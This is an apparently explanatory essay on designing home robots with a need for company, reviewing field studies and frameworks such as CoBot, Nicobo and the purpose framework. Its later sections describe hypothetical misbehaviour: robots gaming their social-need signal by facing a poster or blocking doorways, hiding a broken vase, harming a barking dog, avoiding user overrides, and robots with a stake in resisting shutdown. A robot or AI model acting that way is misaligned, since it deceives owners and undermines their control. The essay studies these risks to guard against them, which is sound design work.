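People who stopped at the robot stayed for 47 seconds on average. Most of those who spoke to it talked about something other than the bread it was promoting. About 17% of those who stopped went into the shop, compared with 4% of all passers-by, though people who already wanted bread may have been more likely to stop.

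Making a robot more noticeable doesn't necessarily make people more likely to engage with it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot that showed its uncertainty to people in a city, most passers-by didn't notice the robot. An animated flagpole did not attract significantly more attention. A sound did, but it did not significantly increase engagement. Most people who noticed the robot turned their heads to watch it and kept walking. Similarly, a person who is reading may glance at a home robot when it beeps, and the robot should not treat the glance as an invitation.

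*From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) tracked passers-by from stopping to buying in a 12-day experiment at a shop. More passers-by stopped when the robot was there, especially when the team combined it with a display fixture. But among those who stopped, smaller shares went on to talk to a clerk, enter the shop, try a product with help or buy something. The share of all passers-by who bought something did not change reliably.

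Part of this drop would be expected if the robot attracted people with little interest in the goods, and clerks said that many of the people it attracted were children. The clerks also held back because they didn't want to interrupt people who were talking to the robot. A robot that is good at getting attention could similarly keep family members from talking to one another. A team testing a home robot should therefore look at what people do after they notice it, including what they stop doing.

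### CoBot's requests for help

A robot that needs something specific can ask for it directly. Manuela Veloso and her group developed the CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *Wheeled wonder*, the robots began driving through the Gates and Hillman centres in 2011, guiding visitors and making deliveries. They carry things in a basket but have no arms, so they ask someone to press the lift button for them.

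In *Next Generation Robot Needs Your Help*, Veloso told MIT Technology Review that it is very hard to program a robot to grasp any object or understand any speech. She concluded that the robots could be fully autonomous only if they asked for help, which her group calls symbiotic autonomy. The robot's planner treats asking for help as an ordinary action and adds it to the plan wherever the robot can't continue alone.

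Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015), in *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, give the wording that CoBot-2 uses at each stage of a lift journey:

| Where the robot is | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Waiting outside | "Please push the up/down button", then which lift is going its way |
| About to enter | "Please hold the elevator door" |
| Inside | Someone to press the button for its floor and say when they arrive |

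Each of the robot's requests is for an action that takes a few seconds. Veloso and colleagues chose lift users as helpers because they are usually waiting for the lift anyway, and would press the button and watch the floor numbers without the robot there. It is much easier for a robot to judge whether people are available when its request fits what they are already doing.

If someone tells the robot to get out on the wrong floor, it detects the mistake once it is outside, plans a new route and asks for help with the lift again. The team also developed software that reads the illuminated floor numbers in the lift, using the majority result from the last three camera images. The robot asks a person only if this fails. Designers can reduce how often a robot interrupts people by giving it ways to meet its needs by itself.

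After CoBot-2 delivers a spoken message, it asks, "Would you like me to repeat myself, or can I leave?" and shows a button for each answer. This lets the person end the encounter without having to think of a polite way to do it.

Rosenthal and Veloso argue in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* that when nobody is at the lift, the robot should travel to offices or other occupied places and bring someone back. MIT Technology Review mentions another solution, emailing the whole office. Both widen the search for a helper, but helping then takes more effort. A person in the lift can press a button in two seconds, while someone at a desk has to stop working, walk to the lift and walk back. A robot should therefore be more willing to wait before asking someone at a desk.

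In two weeks of daily runs, CoBot-2 travelled more than 8.7 km while carrying out people's requests. By the time of *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017), four CoBots had covered more than 1,000 km over three years. Enough people helped to keep them moving, though people in a university computing building may be unusually patient with robots. Veloso and her co-authors also say they assume that the robots' requests for help are simple for humans.

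CoBot asks for help with tasks that people give it, and it has no need for company. The person who ordered the delivery has an obvious reason to help, but the stranger in the lift does not. A home robot trapped behind a closed door with a low battery is in much the same position. It should ask for one quick action and give the reason, for example, "Could you open this door so that I can charge?" The home robot's need for company is harder to put this way because a request for someone's time has no obvious end unless the robot offers one.

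### Showing a need and waiting

Michio Okada, of Toyohashi University of Technology, builds what he calls "weak robots", which depend on people and let their weakness show. His Sociable Trash Box drives up to a piece of litter but cannot pick it up. According to *The Nicobo Robot Companion*, an article on Nippon.com, the robot waits restlessly until someone notices and puts the litter in.

Busy people can walk past, so the robot does not have to judge who is available. It also has little to explain, since the litter is lying next to an open bin. Needs without such a visible object are harder to convey this way. A robot standing restlessly beside an armchair could want company, a clear path or somebody to plug in its charger.

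Innovations Report's *Sociable Trash Box* describes experiments with 108 children aged 4 to 11. How far the children stayed from the robots, and for how long, depended on whether they met one robot or a group of three. The team planned to use these measurements to help the robot decide how close to come and how long to stay when it needed help. Miyake, Yamaji and colleagues (2013) also recorded the angle at which children stood to the robot, in an experiment at a children's developmental centre. These measurements are useful for a robot that has to wait near people without getting in their way, but children playing with a new robot may help more readily than adults who meet it every day.

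Some evidence also suggests that adults respond to a robot in trouble. In *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021), more pedestrians stopped, and stayed longer, when the robot behaved as if it had a problem. The robots were better than human staff at getting people to stop, but the staff had more success with the distribution task that followed. However, the robot was pretending, and people who discover this may be slower to help a robot with a real problem.

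Hayashi writes in *Japan's Robots* that the Trash Box uses weakness as a weapon to coerce people, and that those who help feel a strange satisfaction. Okada describes the goal as a relationship in which humans and robots create value for each other. His example makes that easy to accept because picking up litter is good for everyone who uses the space. A robot's apparent helplessness needs a better justification when only the robot benefits.

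### Nicobo's baby talk

Panasonic's Nicobo applies Okada's approach to a home robot. It is round and knitted, has a short tail, and weighs 1.5 kg. It costs ¥65,000 plus ¥1,100 a month, and Panasonic has sold more than 10,000 since 2023.

Nicobo's "mood" determines whether it answers when someone speaks to it, and it talks in something like baby talk. Okada proposed the baby talk because he thought that if Nicobo spoke perfect Japanese, owners would expect it to understand them and hold a conversation. Baby talk leaves them wondering what it means or wants, which he compares to a dog owner working out whether a barking dog is hungry, wants a walk or wants attention. He thinks people grow fond of the robot through this guessing.

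This reverses the usual aim of making a need understood. It can work because very little depends on the owner guessing correctly. A wrong guess doesn't make Nicobo run out of power or miss a delivery, but the same ambiguity would leave CoBot stuck at the lift.

Some owners like the arrangement. One woman bought two more Nicobos to keep her first company, and another finds it refreshing that hers welcomes her home only when it feels like it. Both stories come from coverage of a meeting for about 150 owners, who had entered a lottery to attend and paid for their own travel. The stories show what enthusiasts enjoy, but they are a poor guide to how many owners lose interest. Panasonic plans to add a large language model to Nicobo but keep it speaking like a two-year-old.

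### Learning what "bada" means

If a robot's sounds have no fixed meaning, the robot and its owner can work out a meaning together. Researchers in Gothenburg and near Paris, including Lola Cañamero, tested this with a simulated version of the humanoid robot Reachy. The robot has needs for food, drink and something new to explore, which the researchers call hunger, thirst and curiosity. It expresses its most pressing need with an invented word, and the person hands it a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear.

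At first, nobody knows what any word means. The robot says a random word, and the person guesses which object it wants. If the object matches the need, the robot receives a reward of 1 and becomes more likely to use that word for that need again. Otherwise, it receives −1. Meanwhile, the person learns which object goes with each word. If someone always responds to "wada" with a cookie, for example, the robot learns to say "wada" when it is hungry.

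The researchers tested whether the robot's response to the right object would speed this up. In one version, each need had its own gesture, so the robot might nod after a drink and wag its antennae after getting the teddy bear. In the other, it used the same gestures at random. Psychologists call the first method differential outcomes training, and studies have found that it improves people's learning and memory.

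In *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of a robot in a pilot with six people, three per version, in sessions of about 10 minutes. The robot earned more reward in the version with a separate gesture for each need, but did not fully learn its vocabulary in either. Participants generally felt happy and in control, though some felt the task lacked a real purpose. Three people per version are too few to show that the gestures caused the increase in reward.

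*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 28 people and three words, "bada", "paba" and "wada". Each person completed 25 trials in each of four conditions, pressing keys on a laptop to hand over the objects. In two conditions, the robot always used the word that had worked best so far. In the other two, it chose a random word one time in ten, in case another would work better.

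The study reports average rewards, which convert directly into the share of correct objects because a right object earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Guessing would give 33% correct. The researchers discarded the first trial of each condition and divided the rest into three blocks of eight trials.

| Gesture after the right object | Robot's choice of word | Correct in first block | Correct in last block |
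|---|---|---|---|
| One for each need | Always the best so far | 45% | 74% |
| One for each need | Sometimes random | 40% | 65% |
| Random | Always the best so far | 50% | 58% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 48% | 63% |

Giving each need its own gesture significantly improved results in the last block (p = 0.017). This is good evidence that a robot should respond consistently when it gets what it needs, because people use the response to work out what the request meant.

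The evidence that experimenting with random gestures helps is weaker. Heikkinen and colleagues conclude that it does, because performance with these gestures improved significantly over time only when the robot sometimes experimented. But comparisons between individual blocks in that condition were not significant after correction, and experimenting made no significant difference to performance in the last block (p = 0.775). When each need had its own gesture, the robot that never experimented did better on average.

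Participants also found the task hard. The researchers counted 11 mentions of confusion and eight of frustration in interviews afterwards, along with eight of fun. Three mentions concerned words that sounded too alike. Every participant had to learn a new set of meanings in each condition, and the earlier ones may have interfered. One person felt guilty towards Reachy for doing badly.

A household robot that already speaks should just say what it needs. Even in the best condition, people still gave the robot the wrong object about a quarter of the time after 17 trials, though they were sitting in front of it and had only three objects to choose from. The researchers instead have in mind memory training for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, where learning the words is the purpose. Neither study included people with these conditions.

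### Openings from a language model

Large language models make it easier for a robot to put its needs into words. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies that combined such models with physical or simulated robots. It groups the models' uses into sensing the context, generating the interaction, and continually aligning it with what people need.

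All three are relevant to starting a conversation. For example, a model could interpret a half-packed suitcase as a sign that someone is busy, compose an opening that mentions yesterday's conversation, and understand "maybe after the news" as a request to return later. But Wang and colleagues describe the research as largely exploratory. The studies' set-ups, methods and measures differ too much to establish a standard way to build or test such a robot yet. The review's search dates from July 2025, so it doesn't cover newer models. The open problems it lists include making the robot's understanding reliable and connecting what it says to its changing surroundings.

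A designer can use a language model to word the robot's request and let the level of the need determine when the robot speaks. When the social deficit reaches 0.50, the control system could give the model this number and the time since the last conversation. The model might produce "I haven't talked to anyone since lunch. Do you have half an hour?", which tells the person what the robot needs and how much time it is asking for. If the model also decided when to speak, the designer could no longer control how often the robot interrupts people simply by adjusting the deficit's growth rate.

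Delay is another practical problem. Clerks in the shop experiment said the robot was sometimes slow to respond. A person who looks up from a book may look down again before the model produces its first sentence, so the robot should prepare that sentence before it approaches.

### Taking no for an answer

People often refuse an interaction without saying no, for example by looking away, answering in one word, picking up a phone or leaving the room. ROBIN and ERICA both back off at signs like these. A home robot should also treat silence as a refusal, because a person who has to say no aloud every time will soon find the robot tiring.

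How long the robot waits before returning should depend on how the person refuses. Suppose it approaches at 16:30 with a deficit of 0.50. If the person says "give me an hour", the designer can have the robot lower its deficit to 0.40, so that it returns at 17:30. A plain "no", or no answer, would still lower the deficit to 0.20, so that the robot returns at 19:30. After any refusal, the robot should say something short, such as "All right", and leave the way it came. Putting on a sad face at this point would pressure the person.

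The robot also needs a way to end a successful conversation. The example robot's need is met when its deficit falls to 0.20, but the person may be in the middle of a story. The robot could ask whether it can leave, as CoBot does. If the person wants to continue and the battery allows it, the robot can stay, since a lower deficit does no harm.

### Initiative based on the person's wishes

A robot can also take initiative without having any needs of its own. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, set out a general framework for robots that decide what to do for a person without instructions. People pursue goals, such as making breakfast, because reaching them has value, and each action on the way has a cost. The robot tries to maximise

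V − C(human) − C(robot)

where V is the total value of the goals the person achieves and the two other terms are the costs of the person's and the robot's actions. To measure how much the robot helps, Patel and Chernova compare this result with what would have happened if the person had been alone. The robot can help by saving the person work or by making it possible to reach more goals. It does harm if the person has to undo what it did.

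One classification has three levels of initiative, based on what the robot knows. A reactive robot knows both the person's goal and how the person will act. At the next level, the robot knows only the goal, as when it helps someone assemble furniture. A robot giving "unprompted" assistance knows neither and has to infer both from the person's past actions.

Their own system for unprompted assistance, GAP, works in three stages:

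1. **Grounding.** A language model reads a log of the person's actions and groups them into goals, such as a cereal breakfast.
2. **Anticipation.** The system learns the usual order of actions for each goal, estimates which goal the person is pursuing now and predicts which will come next.
3. **Planning.** It proposes moving objects that the person will soon need. It checks whether the time is right, whether something else has to happen first and whether the person has accepted similar help before.

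If the person undoes one of its actions, GAP avoids repeating it for a while that day.

Patel and Chernova tested GAP in three simulated households, using records of daily routines. Researchers had previously tested such systems by replaying a fixed record of what a person did and checking whether the robot predicted it. In a replay, a bowl the robot misplaces never gets in anyone's way. Patel and Chernova therefore simulated people who responded to the robot. In one version, these people followed a script and moved misplaced objects when they needed them. In the other, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether to accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else.

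Two earlier systems scored much lower with the language-model user than in replays. On a measure where 1 is perfect, SLaTe-PRO fell from 0.634 to 0.216 and STREAK from 0.677 to 0.002. The next table shows how much work each system saved, as a percentage of the actions the person would have taken alone. "Disturbed" actions are those the person still had to do, but differently, because the robot had put something in the wrong place.

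| System | Saved, language-model user | Disturbed, language-model user | Saved, scripted user | Disturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next actions | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

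A negative number means the robot added to the person's work. With STREAK, the simulated person performed about 160 extra actions for every 100 they would have needed on their own. GAP saved work in both tests, but with the language-model user it saved less than half of what was possible. It was more reliable when helping with a goal the person had already started than when preparing for a future one.

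Refusals were also useful as training data. STREAK keeps learning from records that include its own mistakes, so its errors can lead to more errors. Patel and Chernova tried to prevent this by discarding the robot actions that the user had rejected, but the work saved for the scripted user then fell by 14.3 percentage points, and disturbed actions rose by 19.1 points. A home robot should likewise learn from both the approaches that people welcomed and those they turned down.

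These results come entirely from simulation, and the robot only moved objects. It never had to approach anyone or start a conversation. Patel and Chernova also gave every action the same basic penalty, whether it was carrying a cup or any other task, and added none for interrupting someone. The language model that did poorly on its own was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better. The comparison between replays and responsive users is more likely to hold up, because any robot that acts in a home changes what its owner does next.

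The framework assumes that the robot "derives no inherent value from task completion", unlike a robot with needs. Suppose a chat is worth 5 to someone who wants one and nothing to someone who doesn't, and the interruption subtracts 2 in both cases. If p is the probability that the person wants to chat, the expected benefit is 5p − 2, so a robot that follows the person's wishes approaches when p is above 0.4. The home robot instead approaches when its own deficit is at least 0.50.

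| Robot's social deficit | Person probably wants to chat (p = 0.8) | Person probably doesn't (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Both robots approach | Only the robot with a need approaches |
| 0.20 | Only the robot following the person's wishes approaches | Neither approaches |

The two robots therefore make different mistakes. The robot with a need interrupts people too often if the need grows too fast, even if it understands them perfectly. The robot without a need interrupts people when it misjudges what they want, so changing how fast a need grows can't fix its mistakes. A designer can combine the two rules by letting the robot approach only when its deficit has reached 0.50 and p is above 0.4. This robot will sometimes go without company for a long time, which is acceptable as long as its growing deficit cannot lower the threshold for p.

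## Keeping the robot's needs in line with what people want

Suppose the home robot detects company by using a camera to detect faces, and somebody hangs a film poster in the hall. While the robot stands in front of the actor's face, its social deficit falls by 0.60 an hour, as it would in a conversation. A robot that learns from changes in its deficit will learn to visit the poster.

The robot may even come to choose the poster over people. Half an hour of talk lowers the deficit by 0.30, but if only 59% of approaches lead to a conversation, as in the previous section's example, approaching a person lowers it by 0.30 × 0.59 = 0.18 on average. A visit to the poster always lowers the deficit by the full 0.30.

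The robot could also learn to stand in doorways. People who want to get past have to stop, look at it and ask it to move. If this takes two minutes, the deficit falls by 0.02, and 30 such encounters a day reduce it as much as two half-hour conversations.

A better detector, such as one that requires a face to move and speak, would solve the problem with the poster but not the one with the doorway, where real people are talking to the robot. The doorway problem arises because the robot's need is defined without regard to whether the person wanted the contact. The designer could count only the time after someone has agreed to talk, but the robot might then learn to ask people who are too polite to refuse.

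### Goals that nobody wrote down

If a robot has only five actions, its designer can quickly list the ways it might misuse them. The more a robot sets its own goals, the less complete that list will be. In *What if*, Rolf and Crook discuss robots that create goals outside their original programming. Such a robot estimates how good various future states would be, including states it has never experienced, and adopts a promising one as its goal. For example, a household robot that has run out of tasks might predict that a cake would please its owner and start baking.

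The robot can mispredict what will happen, as when a visitor turns out to be allergic to the cake. It can also misjudge what is acceptable. In two of Rolf and Crook's examples, a robot correctly notices that somebody is unhappy but chooses a terrible remedy. A robot pet phones an escort service for its lonely owner, and a household robot injures or even kills a neighbour's dog to stop it barking.

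Rolf and Crook doubt that ethical rules written in advance can prevent this. A designer who could foresee every situation that needs a rule could also write down all the robot's goals, and the rules in a long list tend to conflict with each other. They suggest giving the robot a built-in value for social acceptance, alongside others such as empathy and obedience, so that it learns to avoid behaviour that drives people away.

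Rolf and Crook concede that people who needed acceptance have done appalling things, and cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A robot can also meet this need by the wrong means. If it breaks a vase, it can keep its owner's approval by hiding the pieces. It may also please its owner by silencing the dog next door. Rolf and Crook have not tested their proposal in an experiment, and they say that they are not arguing for building such machines.

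*Position* (2026), a paper by Ivaxi Sheth and four co-authors, raises a similar concern that AI agents that keep generating new behaviour indefinitely are likely to become harder to predict and control. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary of the paper, *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, calls for ways to monitor whether such systems stay in line with human values as they change. A simple way to monitor a home robot is to look up when its social deficit fell most and check what was going on, which would quickly reveal, for example, an hour spent in front of a poster.

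### The purpose framework

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) set out a vocabulary for this problem in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. They are concerned that curious robots that keep learning without set tasks may learn useless skills or behave in ways that nobody wants.

The framework starts from a purpose, which is what a designer or user wants from the robot, wherever the robot is. The robot holds its own version of each purpose, called a need if the designer built it in and a mission if the robot acquired it while in use. An earlier version of the paper calls both "desires". The robot then has to find goals in each place that fulfil its needs and missions.

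| Term | Robot that handles fruit | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user wants different fruits kept apart | The owner wants company when they have time |
| Need | Keep the battery charged | Keep the social deficit within its range |
| Mission | Sort fruit into different containers | Chat after dinner |
| Goal | Bananas in this basket, pineapples in that crate | A conversation beside the armchair this evening |

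Baldassarre and colleagues consider a robot's need or mission aligned with a person's purpose if the situations that satisfy the robot are the ones that satisfy the person. They call this "triangular alignment" because the person's goal and the robot's goal correspond to the same state of the world. They compare states of the world because people and robots perceive it differently, so comparing what the person sees with what the camera records would not reveal whether the two want the same thing.

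The home robot with the face detector does badly on this test:

| Situation | Does the owner want it? | Does the deficit fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with a willing person in a bright room | Yes | Yes |
| Talking with a willing person in the dark | Yes | No |
| Facing a poster | No | Yes |
| Blocking a doorway | No | Yes |

Only one of the four situations that satisfy either the owner or the robot satisfies both. A detector that recognised live people in any light would correct the second and third rows. Three situations would then satisfy at least one of them, and all but the doorway would satisfy both. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop measures of this overlap, and accept that a partial match may be good enough. For a robot that lives with people, the kind of mismatch matters more than the size of the overlap, because trapping someone in the kitchen is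 much worse than missing a conversation in the dark.

The framework divides the problem into four parts. Alignment means matching the robot's needs and missions to people's purposes. Grounding means finding goals in a particular place that fulfil them. Arbitration means choosing between needs and missions when they compete. The fourth part is learning the skills to reach the goals.

A designer can align a robot with what people want by building a purpose in as a need, showing the robot examples of the result, or stating the purpose in words. Words are convenient, but the robot and the user may connect the same sentence to different situations. Connecting words to a situation, called grounding, is easiest when the robot can see the relevant objects. For example, a robot told to sort fruit can work out a suitable arrangement if its camera finds two apples, two pears and two containers. "Keep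 me company" is harder to ground because it means conversation in one home and sitting quietly in the same room in another.

How well the robot has to perform also depends on the purpose. Someone who just wants the fruit put away needs the robot to have one reliable way of doing it, while someone who wants it to learn to handle fruit for later jobs needs it to manage every kind. If it succeeds with 90% of apples, 60% of pears and 30% of bananas, the first person can judge it by its best result, 90%, and the second by its average, 60%. When the robot's purpose is to keep people company, using its best result is risky, because it could score well by pleasing one member of a family while annoying the other three.

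For simplicity, Baldassarre and colleagues consider only objectives that the robot can reach and finish, and leave out objectives of keeping something in a certain state. This gap in their framework matters for robots with needs, because a need for company requires keeping a variable in range day after day.

### When purposes compete

Baldassarre and colleagues describe two ways for a robot to choose between competing purposes. Under a strict ranking, the robot must satisfy a higher purpose to a set level before it attends to a lower one. Under a more flexible method, priorities shift with the situation and the robot picks a purpose at random, with higher-priority purposes more likely to be chosen. Romero, Bellas and Duro had earlier worked on having the robot balance its drives by itself, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*.

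Flexible choice suits a decision between exploring the hall and exploring the kitchen, but it is a poor way to protect someone's sleep. Suppose keeping quiet has a priority of 5 and seeking company a priority of 2. Under the usual formula, called softmax, the robot seeks company with probability

e² / (e² + e⁵) = 0.047

or about 5%. If it makes a decision every ten minutes between 20:30 and 06:30, it makes 60 decisions and goes looking for company about three times a night.

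Baldassarre and colleagues also imagine a user who corrects a robot step by step. The robot needs energy, and it also has a social need that it satisfies by reaching a smiling person. The user first gives it the mission of visiting people during the day. This rewards daytime visits but doesn't discourage night visits, so the user adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for charging at night. A robot that disturbs someone and then charges ends the night with −10 + 1 = −9. In another version, the user also cuts the mission's priority from 10 to 5. The robot then divides its days between visiting and charging, and leaves people alone at night.

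The scenario is hypothetical, but real users are likely to make the same mistake of telling a robot what they want and assuming it will infer what they don't want.

### Asking until the user agrees

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) built a system that uses language models in three stages to turn a spoken or written request into missions and drives. Romero and Duro also worked on the purpose framework, and the system is an attempt to put its ideas into practice.

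| Stage | Model | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | phi4:14b | A clear description of the request, which the user confirms |
| Missions | phi4:14b | A list of results to achieve, each with a weight |
| Drives | GPT-4.1 | A formula for each mission that should reach zero only when the robot has fulfilled it |

The user can add a picture of the intended result, and another model, GPT-4o, describes it in words. The language models supply the drives as formulas, which the designer can inspect. The robot learns how to reduce these drives, and the models do not control its movements.

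The robot also has an "alignment need", which leads it to ask questions until it has a coherent version of what the user wants. The user decides when it has one, much as a person who asks "Is this what you meant?" waits for the other to say yes. If the robot cannot do what the user wants, it is supposed to say so.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the alignment stage on arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders by size. For each task, they wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They compared the system's descriptions with an ideal description, using a score on which 1 means the same meaning and 0 means no relation.

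The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without any dialogue, a picture significantly improved the result for the apples and the baskets. Dialogue raised the scores much further on all three tasks. A picture then added little to the final score but saved time by reducing the average number of rounds of questions from 4.5 to 3. Without a picture, the robot needed as many as 11 rounds.

This is good evidence that asking helps, though the score is a rough measure. It compares whole descriptions, so two that differ only in "left" and "right" can score as very similar even though they would lead the robot to do opposite things. The ideal descriptions also contain object numbers and coordinates that no ordinary user would mention, which lowers the scores of the original requests.

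The robot can also meet its alignment need in the wrong way. A person who has already answered ten questions may say yes just to make the robot stop. A designer could reduce this risk by having the robot describe one concrete result before it starts, such as "The red apple will end up on your right."

An expert then judged whether the missions and drives would make the robot do the right thing. Far more of the missions were valid with dialogue than without it. The drives for sorting cylinders into baskets were also very good, but those for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace most failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the dialogue. Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when a description was clear, but often different ones when it was ambiguous. The researchers suggest that the robot ask the user again when the drives differ,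 which would be useful because it doesn't rely on the user noticing that something is missing.

### What happens when the robot lets go of the apple

In the apple task, the red apple belongs on the right of the table and the green one on the left. The system produced four missions: hold the red apple, get it to the right, hold the green apple, get it to the left. In simplified form, the drives for the red apple are

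grasp red = |g − 1| + |x(hand) − x(red)| + |y(hand) − y(red)|

place red = max(0, 0.5 − x(red))

Here g is 1 when the gripper is holding something and 0 when it is empty, and x increases from left to right, with the middle of the table at 0.5. The green apple's grasping drive has the same form, and its placing drive is max(0, x(green) − 0.5).

Suppose everything lies in one row, so the y terms are zero. The red apple starts at 0.2, the green one at 0.8 and the empty hand at 0.5.

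| Moment | Grasp red | Place red | Grasp green | Place green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Holding red at 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Holding red at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Red released at 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Holding green at 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Green released at 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The grasping drive rises again when the robot releases the apple, from 0 to 1.0. By the end, both apples are where the user wanted them, yet the drive to grasp the red one is 1.4, higher than at the start. This does no harm if the control system treats each mission as finished once the robot has achieved it. But if the system keeps all four drives active, as it would with needs, the robot has a reason to pick up an apple again as soon as it has sorted them. It also has a reason not to release the red apple, since doing so raises two drives and lowers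 none.

Another flaw in the formula is that it doesn't account for which apple is in the gripper. If the robot carried the red apple to 0.8 and held it right over the green one, the drive to grasp green would fall to zero. As with the face detector and the poster, something that merely resembles what the user wanted can satisfy the drive.

The designer can easily fix both faults by switching off each grasping drive once its apple is in place and making the gripper term depend on the object the robot is holding. But someone has to notice the faults first, and that would probably be harder in a system more complex than these short formulas about two apples on a table.

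### From table-tops to company

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also connected the system to a complete robot, both simulated and real. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. A robot guided only by novelty took more steps, but this comparison is a weak test because such a robot has no particular reason to put a cylinder in a box. A comparison with drives written by an engineer would show more clearly how good the generated drives are.

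All these tasks have a visible result that stays the same while the robot works. For example, the robot's sensors can detect whether an apple is on the right. A request such as "Keep me company in the evening, but don't get in my way" is different. A language model could easily write a drive for the first half, such as the share of a 30-minute conversation still to come. For the second half it would need a measure of being in the way, and the robot has no sensor for that. The model should tell the user this, because a formula that left out the second half would look fine but make the robot a nuisance.

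People's wishes about company also change faster than their wishes about apples. Someone who confirms on Monday that they want a chat after dinner may have a headache on Tuesday. A single confirmation is therefore weaker evidence of what they want than it was in the table-top setting, and the robot still has to check each time whether they are available.

The dialogue also doesn't change the needs the designer built in. A user can add a mission, but the social deficit keeps growing at the rate set in the factory. If that rate is wrong for the household, the robot's social need will compete with the mission every day, even if the robot understands the mission perfectly.

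The system uses language models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably write better formulas, but they could not supply a wish that the user has not expressed.

### Limits on a home robot's needs

No method guarantees that a robot's needs match what people want, so the designer should also limit what the robot may do to meet those needs. Rolf and Crook's objection to rules applies less to a limit such as "no visits after 20:30", because the designer doesn't have to foresee why the robot might want to visit. The robot should not be able to change these limits through learning.

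The robot's priorities should be fixed, with people's safety first, their requests second as long as the battery allows, and the robot's own needs last. Those needs compete through the motivation formula. ROBIN's fixed ranking of motives shows that the idea is practical, but there is no evidence that people are better off with such a robot. The ranking also needs a point at which safety counts as satisfied, because a robot that had to remove every conceivable risk first would never carry out a request such as fetching someone's glasses.

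A daily cap on approaches protects people from a need that grows too fast, but the robot can reach the cap too early in the day. With a growth rate of 0.20 an hour and a cap of four approaches a day, the home robot would approach its owner at 08:00, 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00, leaving none for the evening, when the owner might like company. A minimum gap of three and a half hours between approaches works better, because it spreads the same four visits over 08:00, 11:30, 15:00 and 18:30.

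The designer also has to define what counts as an approach. If only driving up to someone counts, a robot that has used up its visits can still wait in a doorway for people to come to it, so the cap should cover any encounter that the robot causes. No one appears to have tested a daily cap with real users. The limits on repetition in Mini and Pepper work over much shorter periods, and their effect on people is unknown.

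The best-developed case for quiet hours comes from Baldassarre and colleagues, who argue from an imaginary user rather than a test. Their user relies on a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. In one version of the framework, the robot also multiplies each value by the priority of the need or mission it belongs to. If the user later halves a mission's priority, all its values are halved, so a penalty of 10 for a night visit becomes 5. A fixed rule that blocks visits for company between 20:30 and 06:30 avoids this weakness, though it should still let the robot wake people if it detects smoke. A robot stuck away from its charger at three in the morning can shut down until breakfast instead of waking someone.

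**User override.** People need to be able to stop the robot immediately and change what it does in future. Mini and CoBot already have simple controls for stopping their current activity. The evidence is strongest for letting people correct a robot's understanding before it acts, since dialogues clearly improved the result in Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' tests. In Patel and Chernova's simulations, a robot also did better when it learned from the actions people had rejected.

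A robot should obey an override immediately, without weighing it against its needs. The override also shouldn't count as a loss that the robot learns to avoid. Otherwise, a robot that loses half an hour of company whenever someone says "go away" could learn to stay out of earshot. This would be a milder version of the resistance to being switched off discussed in the next section.

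## Building robots that protect themselves

The home robot already looks after itself in a small way by driving to its charger before its battery runs out. Some researchers want to go much further and build robots with fragile bodies that detect damage and act to stay in working order. They expect such robots to adapt better to new situations and to care more about people. Critics answer that a robot with a stake in its own survival has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

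### The case for vulnerable robots

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an agent in an unpredictable world needs a highest goal of its own, which is to preserve itself, as living things do. They call for robots with something like homeostasis, whose internal signals would do what feelings do in animals.

A metal robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired has little to protect. Man and Damasio therefore want robots to have soft bodies full of sensors, so that a robot can detect a cut in its "skin" as a threat and start repairing it. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot concerned with its own survival might find creative solutions that no one had programmed.

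The claim about adaptability is plausible. A robot that detects an overheating motor can slow down or use a different arm before the motor fails. But a designer can get much of this benefit by giving the robot ordinary needs to limit heat and wear, without giving it a general goal of surviving.

Damasio bases his claim about people on a comparison with human sociopaths, who can learn to recognise other people's emotions without feeling any concern. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains the worry that developers are building something similar when they train AI systems to predict emotions and produce sympathetic replies. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

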